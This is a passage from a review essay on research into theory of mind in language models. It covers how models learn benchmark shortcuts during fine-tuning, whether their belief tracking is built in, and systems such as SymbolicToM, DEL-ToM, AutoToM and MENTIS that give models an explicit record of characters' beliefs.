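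Some of their own results suggested the opposite. A model with only half a billion weights reached 85.8% on the fourth-order questions. Another, with 1.5 billion, nearly doubled its accuracy on Hi-ToM while its responses became 88% shorter, so it had probably learned a rule that needed little reasoning.

Three months later, Sarangi and Salam (2025) reported a similar experiment and drew the opposite conclusion in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on different combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. The table shows its accuracy on Hi-ToM by order of belief.

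| Hi-ToM questions in training | First order (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) | Fourth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

Lu and colleagues, like Sarangi and Salam, found that a model trained on simpler questions could score about 94% on fourth-order ones. Lu and colleagues counted this as generalisation, but Sarangi and Salam took it as a sign that the model was exploiting a pattern in the stories, since a model that worked through each person's beliefs should do worse on deeper questions. Training on fourth-order questions alone also made the model much worse at first-order ones.

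The groups also chose different tests of transfer. ToMi's stories, like Hi-ToM's, have people entering rooms, moving objects and leaving. Sarangi and Salam used OpenToM, which has longer narratives, and none of their trained models did much better on it than the untrained one (56.9–61.8%, compared with 59.2%). Training on FANToM's two-option questions raised accuracy on those from 27% to 91.5%, but accuracy in listing who knew something or could answer a question fell slightly, from 43% to about 41%. Both kinds of question were about the same kind of conversation, so the model had learned to answer one form of question without getting better at working out who had heard what.

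Lu and colleagues later revised their paper and retitled it *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* They had found that ordinary training on the right answers, with no reasoning, produced a slightly higher score on Hi-ToM than reinforcement learning (86.5% versus 84.5%). They warned that high scores on such benchmarks don't guarantee sound reasoning, but they also found some evidence that the larger model's reasoning was useful. GPT-4o-mini's score on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3% when they gave it this reasoning with the conclusions removed.

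### The pattern in the stories

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* explains much of the disagreement. In Hi-ToM, a rule based only on where the object was when one particular character left correctly answers up to 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. The tomato story shows how such a rule can work. Five people leave a room one at a time, some after moving the tomato. Ella leaves first, before anyone has moved it, and the others see her go. If a question starts with Gracie's belief and ends with Ella's, the answer is where the tomato was when Ella left, no matter how many of the others it names in between. The more people a question names, the more likely it is to include someone who left early, which may be why deeper questions became easier.

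This method works for stories in which people leave a room one by one. It fails when they come back, talk to each other or watch from somewhere else, so a model that has learned only this method will improve little on other kinds of story.

The study checked eight benchmarks for wording that hints at the answer and for simple rules that beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. Four failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam trained on and both that Lu and colleagues used. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on OpenToM, which had passed, and tested it on two other sets.

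| Training | OpenToM (%) | ToMATO, conversations (%) | ExploreToM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| Right answers only | 83.1 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

Only reinforcement learning improved the scores on both unfamiliar sets. The model gained 43 points on OpenToM, but only 3 on ToMATO and 9 on ExploreToM, which is one of the sets with shortcuts. Models trained only on OpenToM's first-order questions provide better evidence of general learning. Their accuracy on second-order questions rose from 45.7% to 74.3% with reinforcement learning and to 65.3% with ordinary training. The researchers also changed stories slightly so that the right answer changed, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On these stories, the model trained by reinforcement learning lost 8 points and the one given ordinary training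 lost 17. So this kind of training can teach a model something general about mental states, but only a modest amount still carries over to new kinds of story.

A more recent approach specifies the form a model's reasoning should take. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026), Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues trained models to write short if-then rules that connect what a character perceives with what she believes and does. They aimed to close the gap that Gu and colleagues found between recognising what Mary knows and predicting what she will do. The method outperformed prompting, ordinary training and free-form reasoning on four benchmarks. Rules from models with at least 3 billion weights also helped GPT-4o-mini. The model still has to work out each rule, but the researchers chose perception, belief and action as what the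 rules connect.

### Whether anyone built it in

The argument that language models track beliefs without hand-coding has three premises:

1. No programmer wrote a belief structure into the model.
2. The training goal does not mention beliefs.
3. The resulting behaviour extends beyond the examples in the training data.

The easiest claim to establish is that a language model has no hand-written belief structure. The model is built from general components such as attention heads, and its weights start as random numbers. Its design has nothing like the separate memory for each character that Grant and colleagues built into their network.

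Language models learn to track beliefs from text whose writers already had a theory of mind, so they can't show how belief tracking could arise where nobody has it yet. But this doesn't mean the writers hand-coded the ability. Text mostly supplies examples of beliefs, without a procedure for updating them. Writers seldom explain that someone who has left the room keeps her old belief, so the model has to extract that regularity from many cases. Children also learn from people who already understand beliefs, and we don't usually call what they learn hand-coded.

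The premise is less certain for models trained on belief questions. During training, Lu and colleagues prompted the model to assume that "an agent witnesses everything and every movement before exiting a room", which is much the same observation rule that Bolander wrote in logic. The scripts that generated the stories also supplied the right answers, so these models did not learn to track beliefs as a by-product.

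Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, though tracking beliefs may help with that, as Kosinski suggests. It is less clear whether developers train models to track beliefs during post-training. Lu and colleagues raised Hi-ToM scores by roughly 40 points with only 3,200 questions and about 12 hours on four graphics processors. Any developer could add such questions, and most don't publish enough for outsiders to check whether they did.

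OLMo 2's checkpoints are good evidence that belief tracking can appear without being a goal of training, because even before post-training began, the 13B model's answers depended on what characters saw. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' search for the test stories is weaker evidence, because they checked the post-training data only for exact matches. That data could still contain false-belief questions worded differently, and the pretraining text very probably includes web pages that describe the Sally-Anne test. Such pages might help a model pass, but their presence in a huge collection of web text doesn't make belief tracking a goal of training.

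It is harder to show that OLMo 2's behaviour extends beyond its examples. The stories were new to it, but its answers may depend on particular words, such as "thinks". In the false-belief version, Marta moves the wine "while David is gone", and in the true-belief version, "David watches" her move it. A model could also learn to favour the old place after "gone" and the new place after "watches", without connecting either word to David. It would then make the same mistake about Marta that OLMo 2 13B made.

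People need these phrases too. The story uses "watches" to tell readers what David saw, and anyone who ignored it couldn't answer. A model should be judged on whether it connects the phrase to the right person and can do without it when the story is worded differently. Newer models are much better at this. Reasoning models solved most of de Haan and colleagues' altered stories, and GPT-5 could give characters false beliefs by arranging on its own what they would see and miss. However, outsiders can't inspect how OpenAI trained GPT-5, and the models that track beliefs well may have been trained specifically to do so. The evidence that belief tracking can be a by-product therefore comes mainly from models that do it poorly.

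### What children may learn from language

Some psychologists think children, too, learn about beliefs partly from language. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite studies that link success on false-belief tasks to a child's command of negation, verbs such as "think" and "know", and sentences that contain another sentence. Most of this evidence is correlational, but some studies suggest a causal effect.

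Language could help in at least two ways. One is grammar. The sentence "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard" can be true even though the clause inside it is false. A child who has mastered such sentences can represent a false statement without accepting it, much as the "thinks" block in memo lets a program hold a second version of the situation. The other is conversation, in which parents, siblings and friends talk about what people want, know and get wrong. Psychologists disagree about whether children need either. Some argue that infants under two pass false-belief tests that don't rely on complex language, while others hold that only verbal tests can show a real understanding of false belief.

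Models like OLMo 2 learn from text alone. OLMo 2 13B became sensitive to what David saw, which shows that text contains some of the information a learner needs. This doesn't show that children use that information, or that they learn from it in the same way. People do better than these models with far less language, and Trott and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from connecting words to the physical world, from social interaction or from innate biological constraints. For example, a child who hears "Daddy thinks it's in the drawer" can also watch Daddy open the drawer and look puzzled.

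The models' mistakes don't refute the hypothesis either. If language is one of several things children need in order to track beliefs, a learner that has only language should make mistakes.

OLMo 2 learned grammar long before it learned to track beliefs, as one would expect if grammar helps. But BLiMP measures grammar in general, and belief tracking would probably come later anyway because it is harder. A more direct test would train two models on the same text, but with sentences such as "Maxi thinks that…" removed for one of them. Researchers could then ask both models where Maxi will look, without using the word "thinks". If only the model trained on such sentences took account of what Maxi saw, this would show that the sentences can teach a learner something about beliefs that the rest of the text does not. Using an amount of text closer to what a child hears would make the result more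 relevant to children.

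## Language models given a separate record of beliefs

Some researchers leave a language model unchanged and attach a separate record of who believes what, much like the databases that early robots kept for each person. They can then test the same model on the same questions with and without the record. If the model does much better with the record, the difference helps show what it was missing. The comparison is fair only if the model gets a similar amount of computation and help without the record, which it often doesn't.

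### One graph for each point of view

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues built SymbolicToM, a program that keeps a set of graphs as it reads a story (*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, 2023). Each graph's nodes are people, objects and places, and a link between two nodes records a fact, such as that the celery is in the basket. One graph holds the real state of the world. Each character's beliefs have their own graph, as does each nested point of view, such as what Bob thinks Alice believes.

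For every sentence, the program goes through four steps:

1. It finds the facts that the sentence contradicts, using a small trained model that judges whether two statements conflict.
2. It asks a language model what is true after the event ("The celery is in the box") and adds the answer as a new link.
3. It counts as a witness every character with a chain of links to the new fact, which usually means everyone in the room.
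4. It deletes the contradicted facts, then makes the same changes in every graph whose characters all witnessed the event.

This is what happens to the celery in a four-sentence story:

| Sentence | Witnesses | Real place | Alice's belief | Bob's belief | What Bob thinks Alice believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob are in the kitchen with a basket and a box. | both | | | | |
| Alice puts the celery in the basket. | both | basket | basket | basket | basket |
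| Alice leaves the kitchen. | both | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Bob moves the celery to the box. | Bob | box | basket | box | basket |

Now someone asks where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery. The program finds the names in order, selects the graph for Bob's view of Alice, and shortens the question to "Where is the celery?" It gives the language model only the sentences used to build this graph. The last sentence isn't among them, so the model answers "the basket". Without the graphs, ChatGPT and GPT-3 both answered "the box" to a question like this.

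The rule for nested graphs assumes that witnesses know about each other, so it fails when Alice secretly watches through the window. If the program leaves her out, her own graph is wrong, and if it counts her as a witness, Bob's graph of her belief is wrong. Bolander's logic handles this case because it represents "Alice sees Bob" separately from "Bob thinks Alice sees him".

The number of graphs also grows quickly, from four with two characters and two levels of belief to 625 with five characters and four levels. Sclar and colleagues used two levels throughout.

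### What the graphs added

Sclar and colleagues tested the program on ToMi, the story set that Le and colleagues designed to remove shortcuts. They first corrected some wrong labels and added sentences to specify which room each container was in. The table shows the accuracy of four models with and without the graphs.

| Model | First-order false belief (%) | Second-order false belief (%) | Second-order true belief (%) | Real location (%) |
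|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | 25 → 96 | 26 → 90 | 14 → 93 | 86 → 77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66 → 95 | 9 → 87 | 2 → 99 | 100 → 98 |
| GPT-4 | 73 → 94 | 64 → 89 | 36 → 98 | 100 → 94 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 67 → 95 | 39 → 90 | 76 → 100 | 63 → 13 |

GPT-4's second-order scores without the graphs, 64% and 36%, are what we would expect from a model that names the old place 64% of the time whatever the characters saw. With the graphs, it no longer has to work out who saw what and only has to say where the celery is according to a few sentences. So the models could already read a location off the right sentences but lacked a reliable way to choose those sentences. Pi and colleagues' results with transparent containers also suggest this.

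The drops in the last column come mostly from how the models interpreted the shortened stories and the questions. Flan-T5-XXL tended to name a room when only one container was left in the text, and the smaller Flan-T5-XL recovered to 96% when the researchers removed the word "really" from the question.

A version of GPT-3 trained on 6,000 ToMi examples did even better on ToMi, at 98.5%. But its accuracy fell to 51%, 68% and 32% on three sets of stories with new structures, such as two false-belief episodes joined together. GPT-4 with the graphs got every question in all three sets right, compared with 58%, 62% and 97% on its own. The graphs also raised GPT-4's accuracy on third-order questions from 26% to 100%, although the program tracked only two levels, so a model can answer third-order questions correctly without a third-order record. Sclar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 succeeded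 because the second-order graph had already removed the misleading sentences.

### Whether scale was enough

Sclar and colleagues predicted that "simply scaling up models will not imbue them with theory of mind", because beliefs are symbolic by nature and stories mostly leave them implicit. For a while, results from newer models fit this prediction. GPT-4o, released a year after their tests, still answered only 62% of ToMi's second-order questions correctly in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 comparison.

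Reasoning models then nearly solved the standard second-order questions that de Haan and colleagues gave them, without being given graphs. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because developers had changed the models' training as well as their size. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* found that size does help in OLMo 2, but the open models that answer without reasoning first still fall short of people. The reason behind the prediction now looks wrong, and so does the conclusion that researchers would have to supply the symbols, since a reasoning model that lists who was in the room is writing its own record.

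### Asking for the character's perspective

A much easier way to get a record is to ask the model for one. SimToM, a prompting method that Wilf and colleagues published in 2023, has the model pick out what the character knows and then answer the question from that alone, without any check on what it picked out.

Zhang and colleagues ran SimToM with GPT-4o on five benchmarks, with uneven results. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71% on Hi-ToM, which goes up to fourth-order beliefs, but only from 77% to 79.9% on ToMi. It fell from 63.6% to 47.6% on MuMA-ToM, a set of scenes with several agents in video and text.

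On BigToM questions about what a character must believe, given what she did, SimToM raised GPT-4o's accuracy on false beliefs from 62% to 75% but lowered it on true beliefs from 63.5% to 25%. The instruction to take her perspective seems to have biased GPT-4o toward attributing false beliefs to her, as longer reasoning did with o3-mini.

### Checking each step against logic

*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) has the model write out its record, called a belief trace, which is then checked. After each line of the story, the model states the belief that the question is about, for example "Mary thinks John thinks the chocolate is in the drawer".

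To train a verifier, the researchers generated 20,000 stories with Hi-ToM's scripts and had GPT-4o-mini write traces for them. A simulator of dynamic epistemic logic, the system of worlds and arrows, worked out the correct belief after every line, so each step got a label of correct or incorrect without human marking. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict these labels. Training took less than three hours on one graphics processor, and the verifier works with any model that can write a trace.

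At test time, a small model writes up to 1,024 traces for each question. The verifier scores every step, and the program adds up the scores of the traces that reach the same answer. Suppose three traces answer "table" and score 0.2 each, while two answer "drawer" and score 0.8 and 0.7. A majority vote would pick "table", but the program picks "drawer" because its total is 1.5, compared with 0.6 for "table".

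The best score for a whole trace is either the lowest of its step scores or their product. One wrong step can invalidate everything after it, so a trace with steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 deserves little trust, even though its average is 0.7.

| Model | Hi-ToM, one trace (%) | Hi-ToM, with verifier (%) | Kosinski's stories, one trace (%) | Kosinski's stories, with verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
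| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.3 | 60.0 | 21.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5 | 64.5 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4 | 81.0 | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 88.8 |

(For Qwen3-8B on Hi-ToM, the verifier chose between partial traces as the model wrote them. This raised the average but lowered accuracy on the object's real location from 96.5% to 80%.)

The baseline in this table is a single trace, so part of the gain could have come from having many attempts. Wu and colleagues checked this by taking a majority vote over the same traces, and accuracy didn't improve as the number of traces grew. The verifier therefore contributes to the gain. The reported gains are probably still somewhat too high, because they use whichever of four rules for combining step scores did best.

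What the verifier learned is less clear. It is bigger than most of the models it helps, and it was trained on Hi-ToM stories, where a rule based on when one character left is enough to answer nearly all the deep questions. A verifier that learned this rule would score well on Hi-ToM without checking any character's beliefs. Kosinski's hand-written stories provide better evidence because they have a different form and include true-belief controls. The gains on those stories were mostly smaller, and the smallest model got slightly worse on false beliefs.

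### A new model of the agent for each question

SymbolicToM and DEL-ToM keep a record of what people believe based on what they saw. Many questions instead require inferring what somebody must have believed or wanted from what she did. To answer these, the 2025 systems build a small inverse-planning model. In the food-truck experiments, researchers chose the variables of such a model by hand, whereas Zhang and colleagues' AutoToM has a language model choose them separately for each question.

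In one of the stories used to test AutoToM, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey sneaks in and nibbles them, and Kavya starts arranging a bouquet with the roses she saw earlier. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM uses GPT-4o to list the events, propose a minimal set of variables, suggest a few possible values for each and estimate all the probabilities needed for the calculation. Ordinary code then combines the probabilities. The first model contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. It gives a probability of 0.5 that she thinks they are fresh, because nothing indicates whether she noticed the damage.

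The program rates each model by a utility:

*U* = −*H* − 0.02 × (number of variables)

*H* is the entropy of the answer, which is zero when the program gives one option all the probability and about 0.693 when it splits the probability evenly between two. The first model scores −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693, so the program adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability rises to 0.97 and the utility to −0.195, and the program stops. In a story with several events, the program starts from the last one and goes back to earlier ones only if adding variables doesn't raise the utility to the threshold.

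The threshold is low. With a penalty of 0.06, as in Kavya's second model, the program accepts any two-option answer to which it assigns a probability of about 67%. The utility measures only confidence, so a bad estimate from GPT-4o can end the search on a wrong answer.

Over the five benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 65.4% for SimToM. Models that the researchers specified by hand did only slightly better, at 82.7%. Removing parts of the system shows what each one is worth:

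| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens per question (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoToM | 80.9 | 11.3 |
| Keeps unlikely hypotheses | 80.2 | 17.3 |
| Always uses every event | 78.0 | 21.6 |
| Never adds variables | 76.9 | 11.0 |
| Always uses the same full set of variables | 72.0 | 15.0 |
| Uses only the last event | 68.7 | 7.2 |

More structure isn't always better. Using the full set of variables every time did worse than using the minimal models AutoToM starts from. On ToMi, where the questions are only about who saw what, SymbolicToM with GPT-4o scored 98.6%, compared with 88.3% for AutoToM. Zhang and colleagues tested SymbolicToM only on ToMi because its rules for building graphs rely on that dataset's fixed sentences.

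Gelpí and colleagues separated the arithmetic from the language model, which proposes hypotheses about an agent's preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. In one test, a man walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back to the Chinese one. The full system, using GPT-4o, assigned a 48.4% probability to the correct ranking of his preferences (Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican). GPT-4o alone assigned it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when asked to think step by step.

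The researchers then had the language model also do the final calculation, instead of leaving it to code. This made no difference for GPT-4o but made the results clearly worse for smaller models such as Gemma 2 and Mixtral, so the explicit method helps small models partly by getting the multiplication right.

Gelpí and colleagues also compared methods on 300 questions from the MMToM-QA benchmark about the goals of people searching an apartment. GPT-4 got 34% right on its own, 40.7% with SimToM, 47.7% with a version of SymbolicToM and 67.5% with their own inverse planner. People got 74%. On questions about someone who had just updated a belief, SymbolicToM got none right and the inverse planner got 80.4%. But when the person's belief was false, SymbolicToM got 66.7% and the inverse planner 46.6%.

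Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, took the probabilities from much larger models. They trained a small model on simulated household scenes, then used it to steer a large one:

new probability ∝ large model's probability × (trained small model's probability ÷ untrained small model's probability)

Suppose the large model assigns equal probability to opening the fridge and opening the cabinet. If training raised the small model's probability for the fridge from 30% to 60%, steering raises the large model's to about 78%. This planner answered 81.3% of all the MMToM-QA questions correctly, 4.6 points more than the best earlier system, while people scored 93%. When the models had no special training, replacing one with 8 billion weights with one with 405 billion raised accuracy only from 65.2% to 69.4%.

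### Simulating the room and the minds in it

*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, July 2026) extends the record beyond beliefs. A world model is an AI system that predicts how a scene will change. Fei and Zhao argue that such a model should also predict changes in what people believe, want, feel and consider acceptable. They test this with MENTIS, a pipeline of prompts around an existing language model.

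In one example, Alice has hidden a gift in the closet, and Bob is searching the living room for it. MENTIS records the physical scene and everyone's mental state, then works out what Alice can see and infer. It splits each action she might take into a physical part, such as pointing at the kitchen, and a mental part, such as misleading Bob. It predicts how each action would change the scene and people's mental states. It then scores each option on whether it fits Alice's beliefs and goals, is physically possible and is socially appropriate, and uses a fixed rule to choose one.

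The researchers compared this with simpler methods on 448 scenes, each with six possible next actions. The results are F1 scores, which here are close to the percentage of right answers.

| Method | Average of eight models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 63.3 | 56.9 | 69.6 |
| Think step by step | 74.6 | 68.0 | 79.2 |
| Think six times and vote | 77.9 | 73.2 | 83.6 |
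| Write free notes about the scene first | 80.3 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Fill in a structured physical and mental state | 82.6 | 77.0 | 87.5 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 | 84.9 | 90.7 |
| People | 98.5 | | |

Fei and Zhao conclude that explicit mental modelling is necessary for predicting what people will do, citing a 12.1-point drop when the mental part of MENTIS is removed. But the reduced pipeline scores 75.8, below a simple vote, so it is a poor substitute for a model without an explicit record. Such a model can still consider what Alice believes when it thinks step by step. The full pipeline's 10-point lead over voting is a fairer measure of its benefit.

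They also stress that the gain over direct answers is largest in interpersonal scenes, at 26.4 points, compared with 14 in scenes about objects. The gains over voting are much closer, at 7.7 and 5.8 points, so ordinary reasoning had already supplied most of the extra benefit in the interpersonal scenes.

*Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang, 2026) describes a different system, also called a Mental World Model, that simulates how a person's past experience shapes later mental states. Wang reports a gain of 28.7 points in predicting mental states and behaviour.

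### What people still write by hand

| System | Written by hand | Supplied by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| SymbolicToM | The graphs, their depth and the rule that everyone in a room sees what happens there | What is true after each event, and the final answer |
| SimToM | A two-step prompt | What the character knows, and the answer |
| DEL-ToM | The logic that labels the training steps, and the format of the trace | The traces, and the verifier's scores |
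| AutoToM | The kinds of variable and how they can connect, Bayes' rule and the utility | The events, the choice of variables, their possible values and all the probabilities |
| Gelpí and colleagues' planner | The order of the steps, and Bayes' rule | The hypotheses and the likelihood of each action |
| Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues' planner | The inverse-planning model, with beliefs about where objects are | The likelihood of each action |
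| MENTIS | The categories of physical and mental state, the stages and the scoring criteria | The content of every stage |

These systems differ in where they put the observation rule, which determines what each person can see. In SymbolicToM it is still code, as it was in Bolander's logic. In DEL-ToM a programmer wrote it into the simulator, and the verifier learned from the results. The prompt adds conventions from Hi-ToM, for example that a listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. AutoToM and MENTIS use the language model to determine what each person can see, which makes them more flexible but brings back the problem that SymbolicToM's graphs had solved.

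### What a separate record is good for

The clearest benefit of a separate record is that people can inspect it to find where an answer went wrong. Fei and Zhao did this by replacing one stage of MENTIS at a time with the human annotators' version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the correct account of what the character sees and believes added 1.7 points, the correct initial scene added 2.8, and the correct predictions of what each action would lead to added 3.5. The model was therefore weakest at predicting consequences, which they could not have learned from a single final score.

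A separate record of beliefs can, in principle, make a model's answers more consistent. SymbolicToM builds its graphs before it sees a question, so every question about Bob draws on the same record. AutoToM builds a new model for each question, so it could attribute conflicting beliefs to Kavya in different answers. The main scores for all these systems count each question separately. A test like FANToM, which gives credit only for a full set of right answers, would measure consistency directly.

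The evidence on nesting is mixed. AutoToM answered 55% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions correctly, more than double GPT-4o's 25%. But SimToM, which has no mechanism for nesting, got 57.5%. With only 40 questions at each order, AutoToM and SimToM are effectively tied.

### What it costs

The accuracy of a separate belief record depends on how well the system reads the text. When Sclar and colleagues reworded ToMi so that people "slithered" into rooms instead of entering them, SymbolicToM still helped, but it more often failed to add new facts or delete old ones. Some of the information a reader needs isn't in the text. In one original ToMi story, Oliver moves an object while Ethan is in the kitchen, and the story doesn't specify where the containers are. When the object was a hat and the container a box, 80% of people gave the official answer about what Ethan believes. When they were an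 apple and a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because pantries are usually in or near kitchens. A graph without that knowledge gives the official answer in the pantry version too, where most people answered differently.

Fixed categories cause similar problems. SymbolicToM treats everyone in a place as a witness to whatever happens there, which works for a kitchen but not, as Sclar and colleagues note, for someone who is "in the USA". AutoToM can choose among 30 combinations of variables for each event, but it draws the variables from a short list that includes goals and beliefs and omits forgetting and suspicion. MENTIS can represent emotions and social norms, but this requires many more judgements that the language model can get wrong.

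These systems also need far more computation than a direct answer. AutoToM calls GPT-4o about 30 times per question, and DEL-ToM may write a thousand traces. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains, though, since two of the comparisons allow for it, at least roughly. DEL-ToM beat a majority vote over the same traces, and MENTIS beat a vote over six chains of reasoning for all eight models.

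Stronger models usually gain fewer points. Compared with voting, MENTIS added 11.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 7.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol had less room to improve, and in both cases MENTIS closed about 43% of the gap to a perfect score. For the other six models, including Claude Fable 5, it closed between 43% and 52%. On this test, at least, the benefit of structure did not shrink as models improved. By contrast, GPT-4o gained nothing when code did the arithmetic in Gelpí and colleagues' planner. A strong model can probably do without some parts of a record but not others, and a developer can find out which by removing them one at a time.
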